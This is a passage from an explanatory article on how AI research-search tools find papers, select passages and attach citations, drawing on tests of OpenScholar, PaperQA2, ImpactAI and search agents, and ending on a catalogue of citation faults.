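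Most tools instead return only the top k results. According to Tay, the new semantic search in Scopus displays only the top 100. *HiPaper* (2026), a research tool with 131,715 computer science papers, returns 500 by default. If a collection has 140 relevant papers and k is 100, the search will miss at least 40 of them, however well it ranks. If only five are relevant, at least 95 of the 100 results will be irrelevant. *Semantic Recall for Vector Search* (2026) reports that queries with few relevant results among their nearest neighbours are common.

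If the first search's cut-off excludes a relevant paper, later steps can't recover it, because a reranker can reorder only the papers it receives. Rathee, Venktesh and colleagues (2026) call this the bounded recall problem in *Reproducing Adaptive Reranking for Reasoning-Intensive IR*.

Xie, Su and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSyn*, measured how recall changes with k. They searched 140,585 PubMed articles for the studies included in 86 published meta-analyses, which are reviews that statistically combine the results of several studies. With k at 100, keyword search found 64.6% of the included studies, a general embedding search found 77.8%, and an embedding model that the team had trained for this task found 84.2%.

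Doubling k to 200 raised the trained model's recall to 91.7%, but the average list then contained about 17 of the included studies and 183 other articles, so a person or a model has to sort through the extra text. The titles and abstracts in a list of 200 came to about 87,500 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), compared with about 2,000 for a list of five.

For two of the 86 reviews, fewer than 30% of the studies appeared in the trained model's top 100 results. One of these reviews was about how women take part in delivering water and sanitation programmes. Titles and abstracts seldom mention that role, so the relevant papers looked much like other papers on sanitation.

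### What "results considered" means

A Boolean hit count helps the searcher judge the query. In Tay's example, 123,452 hits mean the query is too broad, and five suggest it is too narrow. Early AI search tools showed only their top results, so searchers lost this signal. Some newer tools show a larger number as well. When Tay tried the new Dynamic Search in JSTOR, a library of journals and books, it displayed 52 results and noted that they came from 10,526.

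Tay thinks 10,526 is most likely the size of the candidate pool, the papers that the software gathered before ranking them and keeping the best. A user might easily take it for the number of matching papers, but a pool's size depends partly on the developer's settings.

Suppose that a tool always takes the 10,000 papers closest to the query by embedding and adds whatever a keyword search finds. If the keyword search finds 700 papers, and 174 of those are already among the 10,000, the total is 10,000 + 700 − 174 = 10,526. These settings are invented, and JSTOR's may be quite different. The total would still be at least 10,000 if the user narrowed the question until only 20 papers matched the keywords, or asked a question that no paper in the library addresses.

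So a large number doesn't mean the literature is large, and a change in the number is weak evidence of whether a new query is better. The user also can't conclude that the software classified 10,474 papers as irrelevant, because some may have ranked just below the last one displayed.

### Combining searches and following citations

Keyword and embedding searches often find different papers, which is the main reason to run both. Apurba and colleagues compared the top ten results from each in a collection of 1,000 papers. On average, 21% of the papers on either list appeared on both, meaning the lists shared three or four of their ten papers.

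The team merged the lists with reciprocal rank fusion, a common formula that gives a paper 1/(60 + rank) points for each list it appears on. A paper ranked tenth on both lists gets 2/70, or about 0.029. If the coffee trial came second by embedding and didn't appear on the keyword list, it would get 1/62, or about 0.016, and every paper in the top 60 of both lists would outrank it. The formula favours papers that both methods find, so a tight cut-off after merging can discard papers that only one method found.

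Apurba and colleagues report near-perfect recall for the merged search, but they defined the relevant papers as that search's own top three results, which they acknowledge is circular. Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test in *ScholarQuest*, using 1,111 computer science queries. The merged search found 21.2% of the relevant papers in its top 100 results, barely more than the 20.6% found by embedding search alone.

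Adding an exact filter to an embedding search can help more. Xie and colleagues removed articles published after the year each review's search ended. Recall in the top 20 rose from 53.5% to 66.4%, because later articles no longer took up places on the list. A similar filter for participants' age, where a database has one, would remove the student paper.

A program can find papers by following citations, whatever wording the papers use. If a later review of caffeine and ageing cites the tea trial, a program that finds the review can follow its reference list to the trial. Pan and colleagues built their answer key this way because direct searches can miss papers with different terminology. They collected each promising paper's whole reference list and up to 30 papers citing it, then repeated the step with the best of those.

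The method works less well for new papers, which nobody has had time to cite, and for studies by groups that don't cite each other. Its results also depend on the starting papers. It reached only 19% recall in the earlier OpenAlex test, so it is better to use it alongside other searches.

### The ImpactAI test

The World Bank developed ImpactAI, which answers questions about what works in development from a database of randomised trials. To compare search methods on questions that need every relevant study, the team took 29 systematic reviews and listed the included trials that were also in ImpactAI's database, which held 7,354 trials at the time. They then measured the share of the listed trials that each type of search found.

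In the metadata search, a language model translated the question into the catalogue's labels for programmes, outcomes and countries, and the software returned everything filed under them. In the search by meaning, the software ranked programme-outcome pairs, such as school meals and attendance, by how close they were to the question. A language model then read the closest pairs and kept those it judged relevant.

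| Search | Known trials found (average) | Median time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 45% | 6 seconds |
| Meaning, closest 1,000 pairs | about 83% | |
| Meaning, closest 2,500 pairs | 85% | 77 seconds |
| Metadata and meaning combined | 88% | |

Searching by meaning nearly doubled recall but took about thirteen times as long. An extra minute matters little to a ministry planning a school meals programme, but it would be more of a nuisance in a chat window. The cost of running the model also grows with the number of pairs it processes.

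Most of the gain came from the first 1,000 pairs, and reading another 1,500 added only about two percentage points. This suggests that most of the missing trials ranked far below the cut-off or that the model rejected them. A somewhat larger k would not recover either group. Adding the metadata search recovered about a fifth of what the search by meaning had missed (3 of 15 percentage points), even though it was much weaker on its own.

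The 45% is a poor guide to what an expert can do with Boolean search. It comes from one automatic translation into one catalogue's labels, with no librarian to add synonyms or correct a bad match. The thirteen expressions in *The Illusion of Replacement* found about 86% of known papers, although they searched a different literature and had been tuned against those same papers.

The test also counts only trials that were already in the database. Multiplying a search's recall by the collection's coverage gives an estimate of how much of the whole literature the search finds. Suppose a collection has 60 of the 100 relevant trials that exist (an invented figure, not an estimate for ImpactAI). A search with 85% recall would find 0.85 × 60 = 51 trials, or 51% of all the relevant ones.

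With the same 60% coverage, the combined search would find about 53 trials and a perfect search would find 60. If the developers raised coverage to 80% and left the search at 85%, it would find 68. Adding those trials to the collection would therefore help more than any improvement to the search.

The World Bank's own test of ImpactAI supports the claim that users see most of the relevant trials in the database, but not the home page's promise of "all the randomized trials that inform your question". The database has grown to more than 15,000 trials since the test. The closest 2,500 are now drawn from a larger pool, so recall at that depth may have changed.

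### Agents that search again

An agent can run more than one query. On the caffeine question, it could take the term "digit span" from the abstract of the coffee trial, search for it, and find trials that the first query missed. It can also follow citations, or split a question into parts and search for each one.

Much of the benefit seems to come from turning a long question into a short query. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), an agent for meta-analysis, instructs its model to write short keyword phrases, add words such as "trial" where they fit, and avoid Boolean operators unless essential. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, tested the effect of rewriting with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. They gave the model 540 questions, each describing one paper, and a keyword search over 3.16 million records and several thousand full texts.

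When the agent was told to search with the full question, the right paper appeared in its results for 38% of the questions. When it wrote its own short queries, that rose to 88%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 17.8% to 24.6%. For 277 of the 540 questions, the agent with short queries had the right paper in its results, never opened it, and gave a wrong answer. Even when the paper first appeared in the top five, the agent failed to open it nearly half the time.

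Li and Zhao then made the agent look inside a paper after each search before it could search again or answer. The agent read 27% more, but its accuracy stayed at 24.6% because it got 60 more questions right and 60 wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Most of the additional reading was in the wrong papers, as the agent opened the right one for 199 questions, up from 191.

Short queries also affect which search method works best. In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the agent DR Tulu with BM25, the standard keyword formula, and with two embedding searches. On questions about a single paper, with ten results per search, the agent found the paper 81.2% of the time with BM25 and 63.0% with the better embedding search. They attribute this to the agent's habit of writing strings of keywords, which suit BM25 but carry little meaning for an embedding model to match. Embedding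 search did better in the MetaSyn test, where the query was a full question with details of the population and treatment.

With five results per search instead of ten, BM25 fell to 75.8% and the better embedding search to 46.9%. On open-ended questions, where many papers count as correct, the two methods performed similarly, and neither passed 33% recall.

### One paper or all of them

Several tests from 2026 measure how well agents find a whole set of papers. Hu and colleagues gave agents 600 single-paper questions and 600 open-ended ones, across computer science, natural science, healthcare and the humanities. *AutoResearchBench* (2026), the source of Li and Zhao's questions, has "Deep" tasks with at most one correct paper and "Wide" tasks with an average of about nine. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests whether agents can find the papers that experts cited in published surveys. Pan and colleagues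 also compared several language models on 100 of their own queries, giving each model the same search tools.

| Test | Best model or agent | Finding one paper | Finding the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-5 | 71.7% correct | 26.3% recall, with the two main papers counting double |
| *AutoResearchBench*, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and others | 9.4% correct | 9.3% overlap |
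| *TaxoBench*, latest re-test | Best of three agents | | 25.1% recall |
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | | 64.8% recall |

GPT-5 was much better at finding one paper than at collecting a set. *INSPIRE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents asked to find earlier work that would help solve an open research problem.

*AutoResearchBench* looks like an exception, because both its scores are low. Its Deep questions avoid main findings and dataset names and use details from deep inside the paper, such as how much of the variance the first three components explained. Li and Zhao scored 24.6% on the answerable Deep questions, well above April's best score, but they used different search tools and had stored the full text of many of the target papers. The Wide score is the number of correct papers found, divided by the number of distinct papers on the agent's list and the correct list combined.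 An agent that listed nine papers, including one or two of the nine correct ones, would score about 9%.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest recall in the table and searched far more, making about 64 tool calls per query and looking at about 1,100 candidate papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 32 calls, looked at about 420 papers, and reached 41.5% recall. The number of searches probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol also found more new papers per search, using queries that averaged three words compared with Gemini's five. In Hu and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash searched nearly twice as often as GPT-5 on single-paper questions and did much worse. In *TaxoBench*, the newer agents raised recall mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

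Language models chose the correct papers for Pan and colleagues' answer key from titles and abstracts. Three experts checked a sample from the full set and agreed with 86% of the papers the models had accepted. Researchers then corrected the 100 queries used to compare models. All the queries are about computer science, so the 64.8% may not carry over to medicine or history. Models released since these tests may well do better.

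Agents had particular trouble with exclusions. GPT-5.6 Sol found 81.7% of the relevant papers for queries that named a dataset or an experimental setting, but only 40.5% for queries that limited the scope, such as by excluding a topic. One query was for work on remote replication (copying data to a distant site) but not local replication. Three search agents each found none of the eight correct papers because they used the excluded topic as a search term. A Boolean search can apply an exclusion exactly with NOT, but it also drops relevant papers that mention both kinds of replication.

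More searching doesn't always find the missing papers. In *ScholarCatalyst*, about half of the papers agents should have found appeared in none of their searches. Some follow-up searches recovered a paper that the first search had ranked below 100th. Others narrowed to a subtopic and moved away from the papers the agent still lacked.

Rerunning the whole agent may help, because its searches can differ each time. AutoResearchBench's results page, *High-Difficulty Academic Research Benchmark*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the Wide tasks rose from 6.2% with one run to 12.7% with the best of sixteen. On the Deep tasks, Kimi-K2.5's score rose from 6.0% to 24.2%. Picking the best run requires the answer key, which a real user doesn't have. Someone who needs every study could pool the papers from all sixteen runs and screen the combined list.

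## Selecting passages and writing the cited answer

A search can return hundreds of passages, but the model often writes its answer from about ten. The system has to choose those ten, draft an answer and attach the citations. OpenScholar and PaperQA2, both from 2024, do this in different ways, and both teams tested their systems with one step removed at a time. The language models in those tests are now old, but later tools still use parts of the designs. According to Ai2, OpenScholar led to the report writer in Asta, its current research assistant. *Medea*, the drug-discovery agent, passes the papers it has screened to a report-writing module based on OpenScholar.

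### How OpenScholar picks ten passages

To answer the earlier question, "Does caffeine improve short-term memory in older adults?", OpenScholar gathers candidate passages from its own collection, Semantic Scholar and the web. An embedding search of the collection returns the 100 closest passages. Semantic Scholar's search works poorly with long questions, so a language model first turns the question into keywords. The web search uses the original question and covers only academic sites.

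The resulting pool has more than 100 passages and sometimes as many as a thousand. The full text of a 5,000-word open-access paper adds 20 passages.

OpenScholar then sorts the pool with a reranker, a model that processes the query and one candidate passage together and scores the passage's relevance. An embedding search can't process them together, because it converts each passage into numbers before anyone has asked a question. It would therefore rank the invented student paper highly. A reranker can lower that paper's score because it processes "older adults" and "students" together. It would be far too slow to run on the whole collection, but it can handle a few hundred passages.

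Asai and colleagues trained the reranker on relevance scores from a language model, Llama 3 70B. They generated questions from paper abstracts, retrieved ten passages for each, and had the model score every passage from 1 to 5. They used passages scoring 4 or 5 as relevant examples and those scoring 1 or 2 as irrelevant ones, and discarded the 3s. The reranker therefore learned from Llama's relevance scores, which may differ from those a specialist on ageing would give.

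OpenScholar then keeps at most three passages from any one paper and raises the scores of papers with many citations. It passes the top ten passages to the model that writes the answer, or the top five if the question is about a single paper. Because of the three-passage limit, ten passages must come from at least four papers.

### The draft, the feedback and the final citations

The model writes a first draft in which each citation points to one of the retrieved passages. It then writes up to three sentences of feedback on its own draft. The feedback can be about organisation, completeness or anything else, because Asai and colleagues didn't give the model a fixed checklist. In one of their examples, the feedback is to add results on other types of task because the draft covers only one.

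For the caffeine question, the feedback might be "The answer covers only coffee. Add trials of tea and caffeine tablets." When the feedback is about missing content, the model also writes a new search query. OpenScholar repeats the search and reranking, adds the new passages to the old ones, and has the model revise the draft before moving on to the next piece of feedback.

The model writes all its feedback after the first draft and doesn't review the revised versions. Asai and colleagues decided against asking for new feedback after every revision because it would slow the system down. They also found that the first set of comments usually covered different aspects of the answer.

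Revision doesn't always help. While preparing OpenScholar's training data, the team had a language model compare first drafts with final versions. The model preferred the first draft about 20% of the time, usually because the final version was over-edited or repetitive. The team could keep the better version for training, but OpenScholar's users always get the final one.

In the final step, the model checks whether the retrieved passages support every claim that needs a citation. If a claim lacks a suitable citation, the model looks for a passage that supports it and cites that passage.

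### What each step contributes

Asai and colleagues removed the steps one at a time and reran the system on 100 computer science questions, with both GPT-4o and their own small model, which has 8 billion parameters. The table gives two scores out of 100. Correctness mostly measures whether an answer contains the points that experts had listed, and citation F1 measures how well the citations support the text.

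| Version | GPT-4o: correctness | GPT-4o: citation F1 | Small model: correctness | Small model: citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 57.7 | 39.5 | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| No reranking | 52.4 | 22.9 | 49.6 | 28.2 |
| No feedback | 55.1 | 31.0 | 51.1 | 50.2 |
| No final citation step | 55.6 | 30.6 | 49.3 | 44.0 |
| No special training | | | 49.4 | 42.3 |

Reranking mattered most, especially for citations. Without it, GPT-4o's correctness fell to 52.4, the same score it got in a plain RAG system with one search and one draft. This is probably because the pool mixes abstracts, web papers and passages from the collection, and only reranking puts them in a common order. If poor passages reach the top ten, the model has fewer good ones to cite.

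Feedback helped GPT-4o but made almost no difference to the small model's correctness, and the small model's citations were slightly better without it. Asai and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more from feedback. The small model's training may also explain the result. The team trained it on finished answers that a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, produced using the whole pipeline, so its first drafts may already include most of what feedback would add.

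With only 100 questions, a gap of one or two points could be chance. The correctness score gives some credit for citing sources, so removing the final citation step could lower the score without making any statement in the answer less true.

### How PaperQA2 works

PaperQA2 gives a language model four tools and lets it decide which to use next. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, which introduced the system, describes each tool.

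The first tool searches for papers with a query the agent writes, which for the caffeine question might be "caffeine memory older adults". By default the tool collects about twelve candidates from services such as Semantic Scholar, obtains the full text of those it has access to, and skips the others. It cuts each paper into passages of about 9,000 characters (roughly 1,500 words), six times as long as OpenScholar's. Neighbouring passages share 750 characters, so a sentence at the boundary usually appears whole in at least one.

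The second tool gathers evidence. An embedding search picks the 30 passages closest to the question, and a language model reads each one separately. It summarises whatever might help answer the question and scores the summary's relevance out of ten. A passage with the coffee trial's digit-span results might get a 9, while one on how the trial recruited retired teachers might get a 2.

The third tool starts from papers whose summaries scored at least 8 and looks up the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. It keeps at most twelve of these, and only those linked to enough of the starting papers, by default a third. In one example, six starting papers cited one paper four times between them, five papers three times, 29 papers twice and 428 papers once. A third of six is two, so the tool discards the 428 papers cited only once. It keeps the six papers cited three or four times, then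 adds the six from the group of 29 that have the most citations overall.

The fourth tool writes the answer, normally from the 15 best summaries. Its instructions tell the model to cite only the sources supplied and to reply "I cannot answer" if they don't contain enough information.

The summaries save a lot of space. Thirty passages come to about 67,500 tokens, while 15 summaries come to about 4,500. But the model that writes the answer isn't given the original passages, so it can't correct a mistake in a summary. Its instructions include a warning that the summaries may contain inaccuracies.

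The agent can search again if it finds too little. In an example from *Journey to superhuman performance on scientific tasks* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024), the question is about the shape of one amino acid in the protein mSandy2. The agent's first query used several technical terms from the question and found one paper with two useful pieces of evidence. A broader query then found two more papers and four relevant pieces of evidence.

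### The option to decline

The developers tested PaperQA2 on 248 multiple-choice questions about details that appear in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract. Each question included the option "insufficient information", which PaperQA2 chose 21.9% of the time. It answered 85.2% of the remaining questions correctly, for an overall accuracy of 66.0%.

Guessing on the questions the system declined to answer might have raised its overall score slightly. But most of the guesses would have been wrong, and their citations would have made them look reliable, whereas a reader who sees "I cannot answer" knows to look elsewhere.

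Declining to answer works less well as a safeguard for questions that need many studies. A system that has found three of twelve caffeine trials has enough evidence to write an answer and no way to detect that it missed the other nine. PaperQA2's agent may answer once it has five pieces of evidence from several sources. That threshold is sensible for a question with one answer but low for a review of a whole literature.

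### What PaperQA2's developers found to matter

Summarising and scoring the passages made the clearest difference to PaperQA2's accuracy, which fell sharply when the developers gave the model the original passages instead. The step also needed a capable model. When GPT-3.5-Turbo or Llama 3 70B wrote the summaries, PaperQA2 did worse than with no summaries, presumably because weak summaries lost details from the original text.

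Accuracy also rose considerably as the number of passages the model scored increased from one to ten, and then more slowly up to about 30.

The agent was also significantly more accurate when it chose its own steps than when it followed a fixed order of search, evidence and answer. The developers attribute the difference to its ability to change its keywords, though it didn't do so often, averaging only 1.26 searches per question.

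The evidence for following citations is a little weaker. The citation tool clearly helped PaperQA2 find the right paper more often. Accuracy also rose, but if the tool had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.069).

Skarlinski and colleagues report that several choices hardly mattered, including the embedding model, the passage length and the addition of keyword matching to the embeddings. To see why, they checked where the passage with the answer ranked for 95 questions for which PaperQA2 had found the right paper. With every embedding model they tried, that passage was in the top 20 more than 95% of the time. A language model then read the top 30, so it could correct a poor initial order. After this reranking, most of the passages with the answer were in the top five.

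These findings apply to a system that has a strong model read 30 long passages for every question. PaperQA2 cost $1 to $3 per query in 2024, compared with about five cents for OpenScholar with GPT-4o. In a cheaper system that passes the top few search results directly to the model, the embedding model and the passage length would probably matter more.

The test also favours systems designed to find a single passage, because each question depends on one passage in one paper and a system can ignore the rest. Skarlinski and colleagues say that about five sources are enough for such questions, but we can't infer from this how many a system needs to summarise every trial of caffeine.

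### How many passages a model can use

Asai and colleagues tested how many passages a model can use well by giving models between 5 and 25 passages on the computer science questions.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model not trained for this task, did better with ten passages than with five. Beyond ten, both its correctness and its citations got worse, and its citation F1 fell as low as 10. Even 25 passages contain only about 6,250 words, less than a tenth of what the model can accept. The version that the team trained for the task didn't decline until about 20 passages, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B was also less affected.

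When PaperQA2's developers compared 5 summaries with 15, 5 gave the highest overall accuracy, and 15 gave the highest share of correct answers among the questions the system attempted. They had expected the opposite, with more summaries increasing the number of questions it got right but also leading to more wrong answers among those it attempted.

*IRPAPERS* (Shorten, Skaburskas and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test with GPT-4.1 that used whole pages instead of short passages. The researchers work at Weaviate, which makes a database for this kind of search. Their collection had 3,230 pages from 166 papers, and each of the 180 questions came from a particular page.

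| What GPT-4.1 received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% |
| The best-ranked wrong page | 39% |
| The best-ranked page | 62% |
| The correct page | 74% |
| The five best-ranked pages | 82% |

Five pages chosen by the search produced better answers than the single correct page. Shorten and colleagues suggest that related pages supply useful context. Some answers may also appear on more than one page, which would help explain why even a wrong page more than doubled the score. Either way, stopping at the first good match would have produced fewer correct answers.

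Many models from 2025 and 2026 can accept far more text than a small 2024 model limited to ten passages. GPT-4.1 takes about a million tokens, so it could fit OpenScholar's largest pool of a thousand passages, which is about 350,000 tokens. With these models, a developer no longer has to discard passages for lack of space.

It is less clear whether a current model would write a better answer from the whole pool, because neither OpenScholar's tests nor Shorten and colleagues' compared a model that reads everything with the same model reading a reranked selection. The closest evidence is Li and Zhao's test, in which extra reading, mostly of the wrong papers, didn't make the agent more accurate. A selection is also cheaper to read. At the price Shorten and colleagues give for GPT-4.1, $3 per million input tokens, reading 350,000 tokens costs about a dollar, while reading ten passages costs about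 one cent. A system that revises its draft three times might cost several times as much.

### Passages cut from their context

A passage can mean something different on its own than it does in the paper. Suppose a caffeine trial's introduction says that "caffeine improved recall by 12%", describing an earlier study of students. OpenScholar attaches the paper's title to each passage, but not the section it came from. A model given the sentence under the title "Caffeine and short-term memory in older adults" could easily report the 12% improvement as the trial's own result.

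In *SF-RAG*, Yu and Liu (2026) tested a method that keeps track of a paper's sections. Their system first identifies the headings and arranges them in an outline. When it splits a long section, it summarizes each part from the paper's title, the part's place in the outline and the summary of the previous part.

To answer a question, the system first picks the two most relevant sections. It scores each section by averaging a language model's rating of how well the heading fits the question and the similarity of the section's text to the question. Suppose someone asks how many people took part in a trial. The methods section might score 0.9 for its heading and 0.5 for its text, which gives 0.7. The introduction might score 0.2 and 0.6, which gives 0.4. The methods section would rank higher, even though the introduction's text is closer to the question. The system then picks passages from the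 chosen sections and gives them to the model in their original order, along with the headings and summaries.

Yu and Liu compared this with ordinary passages on three sets of questions about scientific papers, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. The first pair of columns shows how closely its answers matched human-written answers, and the second pair shows how well the retrieved text matched the evidence people had marked. All scores are out of 100.

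| Question set | Answer score: ordinary passages | Answer score: with sections | Evidence score: ordinary passages | Evidence score: with sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER | 49.5 | 67.1 | 54.3 | 51.7 |
| QASA | 35.2 | 41.7 | 12.6 | 15.1 |
| M3SciQA | 29.0 | 37.7 | 28.8 | 35.8 |

On QASPER, the ordinary passages matched the marked evidence slightly better but led to much worse answers. The model seems to have had trouble using fragments from many places, even when the right ones were among them. In one example, Yu and Liu asked which datasets researchers had used to train an image model and what the original papers were called. With ordinary passages, the system named the datasets correctly but made up one paper's title.

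The gains may be smaller when searching millions of papers. Each question in QASPER and QASA is about a paper chosen in advance, so the system only has to find the right part of it. A language model also has to process every paper beforehand, which is easy for a few hundred papers but takes a lot of compute for 45 million.

### Tables and figures

Much of a paper's evidence is in its tables and figures, which software often misreads or omits. OpenScholar takes its passages from the main text. The invented trial "Tea and alertness in nursing homes" reports its memory result only in a table, so OpenScholar's own collection might not include that result.

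Software that extracts text from a table can also mix up its cells. Skarlinski and colleagues show a table in which some cells contain several lines of text. Their standard extraction software used the same line break within cells as between them, so the model couldn't tell where each entry ended. In a table of trial results, the same mistake could assign the placebo group's score to the caffeine group.

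Early in 2024 the team checked 40 articles PaperQA had written about human genes and found nine errors. In six, PaperQA confused one gene with another between the summary and the answer. In two it misread a table, and in one it treated a reference list as part of the text. The team then had the summariser record the gene's name separately and switched to Grobid, which extracts each section and table on its own. In a later check of 171 statements, outside experts marked 23 as wrong for the source cited. Two of those involved confused genes and none came from a table. The first check counted errors across whole articles and the second counted wrong statements, so it's hard to say how much the changes helped.

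The better extraction didn't change PaperQA2's score on the multiple-choice questions. The correct answers were in the text or figure captions, never in tables, so the test couldn't have shown a benefit. Developers who relied on that score alone might have concluded that reading tables correctly was unimportant.

Another approach is to give the model an image of the whole page. Shorten and colleagues compared page images with text that GPT-4.1 transcribed from the same images. With five pages per question, 82% of answers were correct using the text and 71% using the images.

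They then had a language model write questions about diagrams and charts that should be impossible to answer from the text, and it managed to write 30. Given the correct page, the text version still answered 67% of them, and the image version answered 53%. Evidently, either the surrounding text covers what many figures show, or a good transcription captures it. The papers were all about search technology, though, and a microscope image or a scatter plot may be much harder to put into words.

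A model that reads page images can also transcribe tables that ordinary extraction would garble, but this is expensive at scale. Shorten and colleagues paid 1.7 cents per page, or about 33 cents per paper. At that price, transcribing OpenScholar's 45 million papers would cost about $15 million.

The images were still useful for searching. When each search returned only one page, the image search found the right page for 18 questions that the text search missed, and the text search found it for 22 that the image search missed. Combining the two searches raised the share of questions with the right page ranked first from 46% to 49%.

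### Preference for much-cited papers

OpenScholar uses citation counts twice, to order the Semantic Scholar results and to adjust the reranker's scores. Citations take years to build up, so both steps favour older papers.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a system adds a tenth of a paper's citation score to its relevance score, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A new caffeine trial with relevance 0.70 and citation score 0.1 gets 0.71. An older review with relevance 0.65 and citation score 1.0 gets 0.75. The review ranks higher, although the reranker gave it a lower relevance score, and if only one place is left, the system leaves out the trial.

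PaperQA2 has a milder form of the same preference. Its citation tool uses citation counts to break ties between papers linked to the same number of starting papers. The model that writes the summaries also receives each paper's citation count and journal name, which could influence its scores.

Considering citations can help a system find the standard work on a topic and avoid obscure papers of poor quality. But experts who compared OpenScholar's answers with answers written by people said that the papers it cited were sometimes outdated or less relevant than more representative work. On a question about cooling tiny levitated particles, one expert preferred OpenScholar's answer for its detail but complained that it cited theoretical papers when describing experimental techniques.

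The outdated papers may be due to the collection's cutoff date rather than the citation weighting. The experts asked about recent research in 2024, but the version of the collection used in the tests ended in January 2023. Asai and colleagues removed the whole reranker in one test but never the citation weighting alone, so the effect of the weighting is unknown. They suggest using publication dates and links between papers to improve the selection.

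A system can also judge papers by their methods. *Medea* scores each paper for relevance and type of study before its report-writing module receives it. For a question about whether caffeine improves memory, a small randomised trial from last year may be better evidence than a famous survey of coffee drinkers.

### Citations added after the claim

OpenScholar's final step can attach a source to a claim that the model wrote from memory.

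The step improves the citations on average, since scores are lower without it. Some of the claims probably came from a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. But the measure checks only whether the cited passage supports the sentence, not where the claim came from.

The main risk of writing a claim first and then searching for support is one-sided evidence. Suppose the model writes from memory that caffeine improves recall in older adults, and the ten retrieved passages include one trial that found an improvement and two that found none. The search will find the first trial, and the citation will be accurate even though most of the retrieved evidence does not support the claim. A reader who checks only the cited paper won't notice the problem, because that paper does support the claim.

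The model may also accept a passage that is only loosely related. If the draft says that caffeine helps older adults more than younger ones, the model may accept a trial that tested only older adults because it shares most of the sentence's words, even though it can't support the comparison. The model that wrote the claim also checks it, so it may repeat its original mistake.

PaperQA2 asks the model to cite its sources while writing, which should keep claims closer to the evidence, but the model can still write a claim from memory and attach a source to it. A developer could make the final step stricter by having the model search for passages that contradict a claim as well as passages that support it. If the model finds no support, it could delete the sentence or leave it visibly uncited.

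## Checking that each cited paper supports the sentence

A working link shows only that a paper exists. To find out whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it, a reader has to compare the two, and they can disagree in several ways.

### Six citation faults

Suppose that the invented trial "Caffeine and short-term memory in older adults" gave 120 people over 65 a caffeine tablet or a placebo and asked them to recall a list of 15 words. In the morning, the caffeine group recalled 7.4 words on average and the placebo group 7.0. In the afternoon, the groups did equally well. The paper's introduction also mentions an earlier study in which caffeine improved students' recall by 12%. An answer about caffeine could go wrong in any of these ways:

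| Fault | What the answer says | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Caffeine helps people over 80 most, citing "Caffeine and recall in the very old" | No such paper exists |
| Wrong paper | Older adults recalled 7.4 words after caffeine, citing the tea trial | The result comes from the caffeine trial |
| Overstated claim | Caffeine prevents memory loss in old age, citing the caffeine trial | The trial measured recall on a single day |
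| Lost condition or population | Caffeine improves recall in older adults, citing the caffeine trial | It did so only in the morning |
| Finding credited to a paper that only cites it | Caffeine improves recall by 12%, citing the caffeine trial | The figure comes from the earlier study of students |
| Merged findings | Morning coffee improves older adults' recall of word lists, citing the coffee and caffeine trials | One trial tested coffee on digit span and the other tested tablets on word lists |

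A sentence can be accurate and still cite the wrong paper. Jeong (2026) reports an example in *OpenBioRQ*, a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions. An agent wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine had remained about 91% effective against symptomatic disease. The figure was roughly right, and the agent named the right trial, but the PubMed ID it gave belongs to an eye study with no mention of a vaccine.

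Human authors make these mistakes too. In one well-known case, a 1980 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* described opioid addiction among hospital patients, but later papers cited it as evidence that addiction was rare among patients in general. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024) mentions an analysis suggesting that inaccurate citations of the letter may have contributed to the opioid epidemic in the United States.

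Sarol and colleagues also divide citation errors into major and minor. An error is major if the cited paper contradicts the claim, fails to substantiate all of it, or is unrelated to it. Minor errors include oversimplified findings, misquoted numbers and findings taken from another paper.

Many researchers count it as an error to credit a finding to a paper that only cites it, even if the finding is real. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, give three reasons: readers can't find the original result in the cited paper, the people who produced it get no credit, and second-hand citations are themselves often inaccurate.

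Merged findings are probably the hardest errors to notice, because a reader who opens either paper will find half of the sentence there. Even specialists miss simpler errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), experts examined a model's answers about research papers. They found some information attributed to the wrong paper but rarely caught invented citation details. One expert noticed such an error only because it was in the expert's own name.

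### Why retrieval leaves most of these faults

Retrieval prevents most fabricated citations by tying each citation to a record in the collection. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence, a RAG tool for clinicians, and confirmed none as fabricated. They didn't check whether the papers supported the tool's claims. In Jeong's test, 0.7% of the agents' 4,863 citations didn't lead to any paper.

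The other five faults remain possible because the model still writes the sentence and selects the citation. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an experiment by van Dort and Heuss on the inner workings of a RAG model. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

Cutting passages from their context causes some of these faults, such as omitting a condition on a finding or crediting a finding to a paper that only cites it. A model given ten passages at once may also combine two of them into a finding that neither reports.

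Citations often seem to lead to the wrong paper because the identifier is wrong. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports a study by Shin and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash used web search to write 270 reviews of cardiology topics. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. Of the faulty references, 77% had a valid PubMed number that led to a different article, and only 0.6% were complete fabrications.

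The news report describes these as real papers cited for claims they don't contain, but a wrong number doesn't show that, because the intended paper may support the sentence. If the models generated the numbers themselves, developers could prevent many of these errors by having software copy each number from the database record. The model could still pick the wrong record.

### Citation recall, precision and F1

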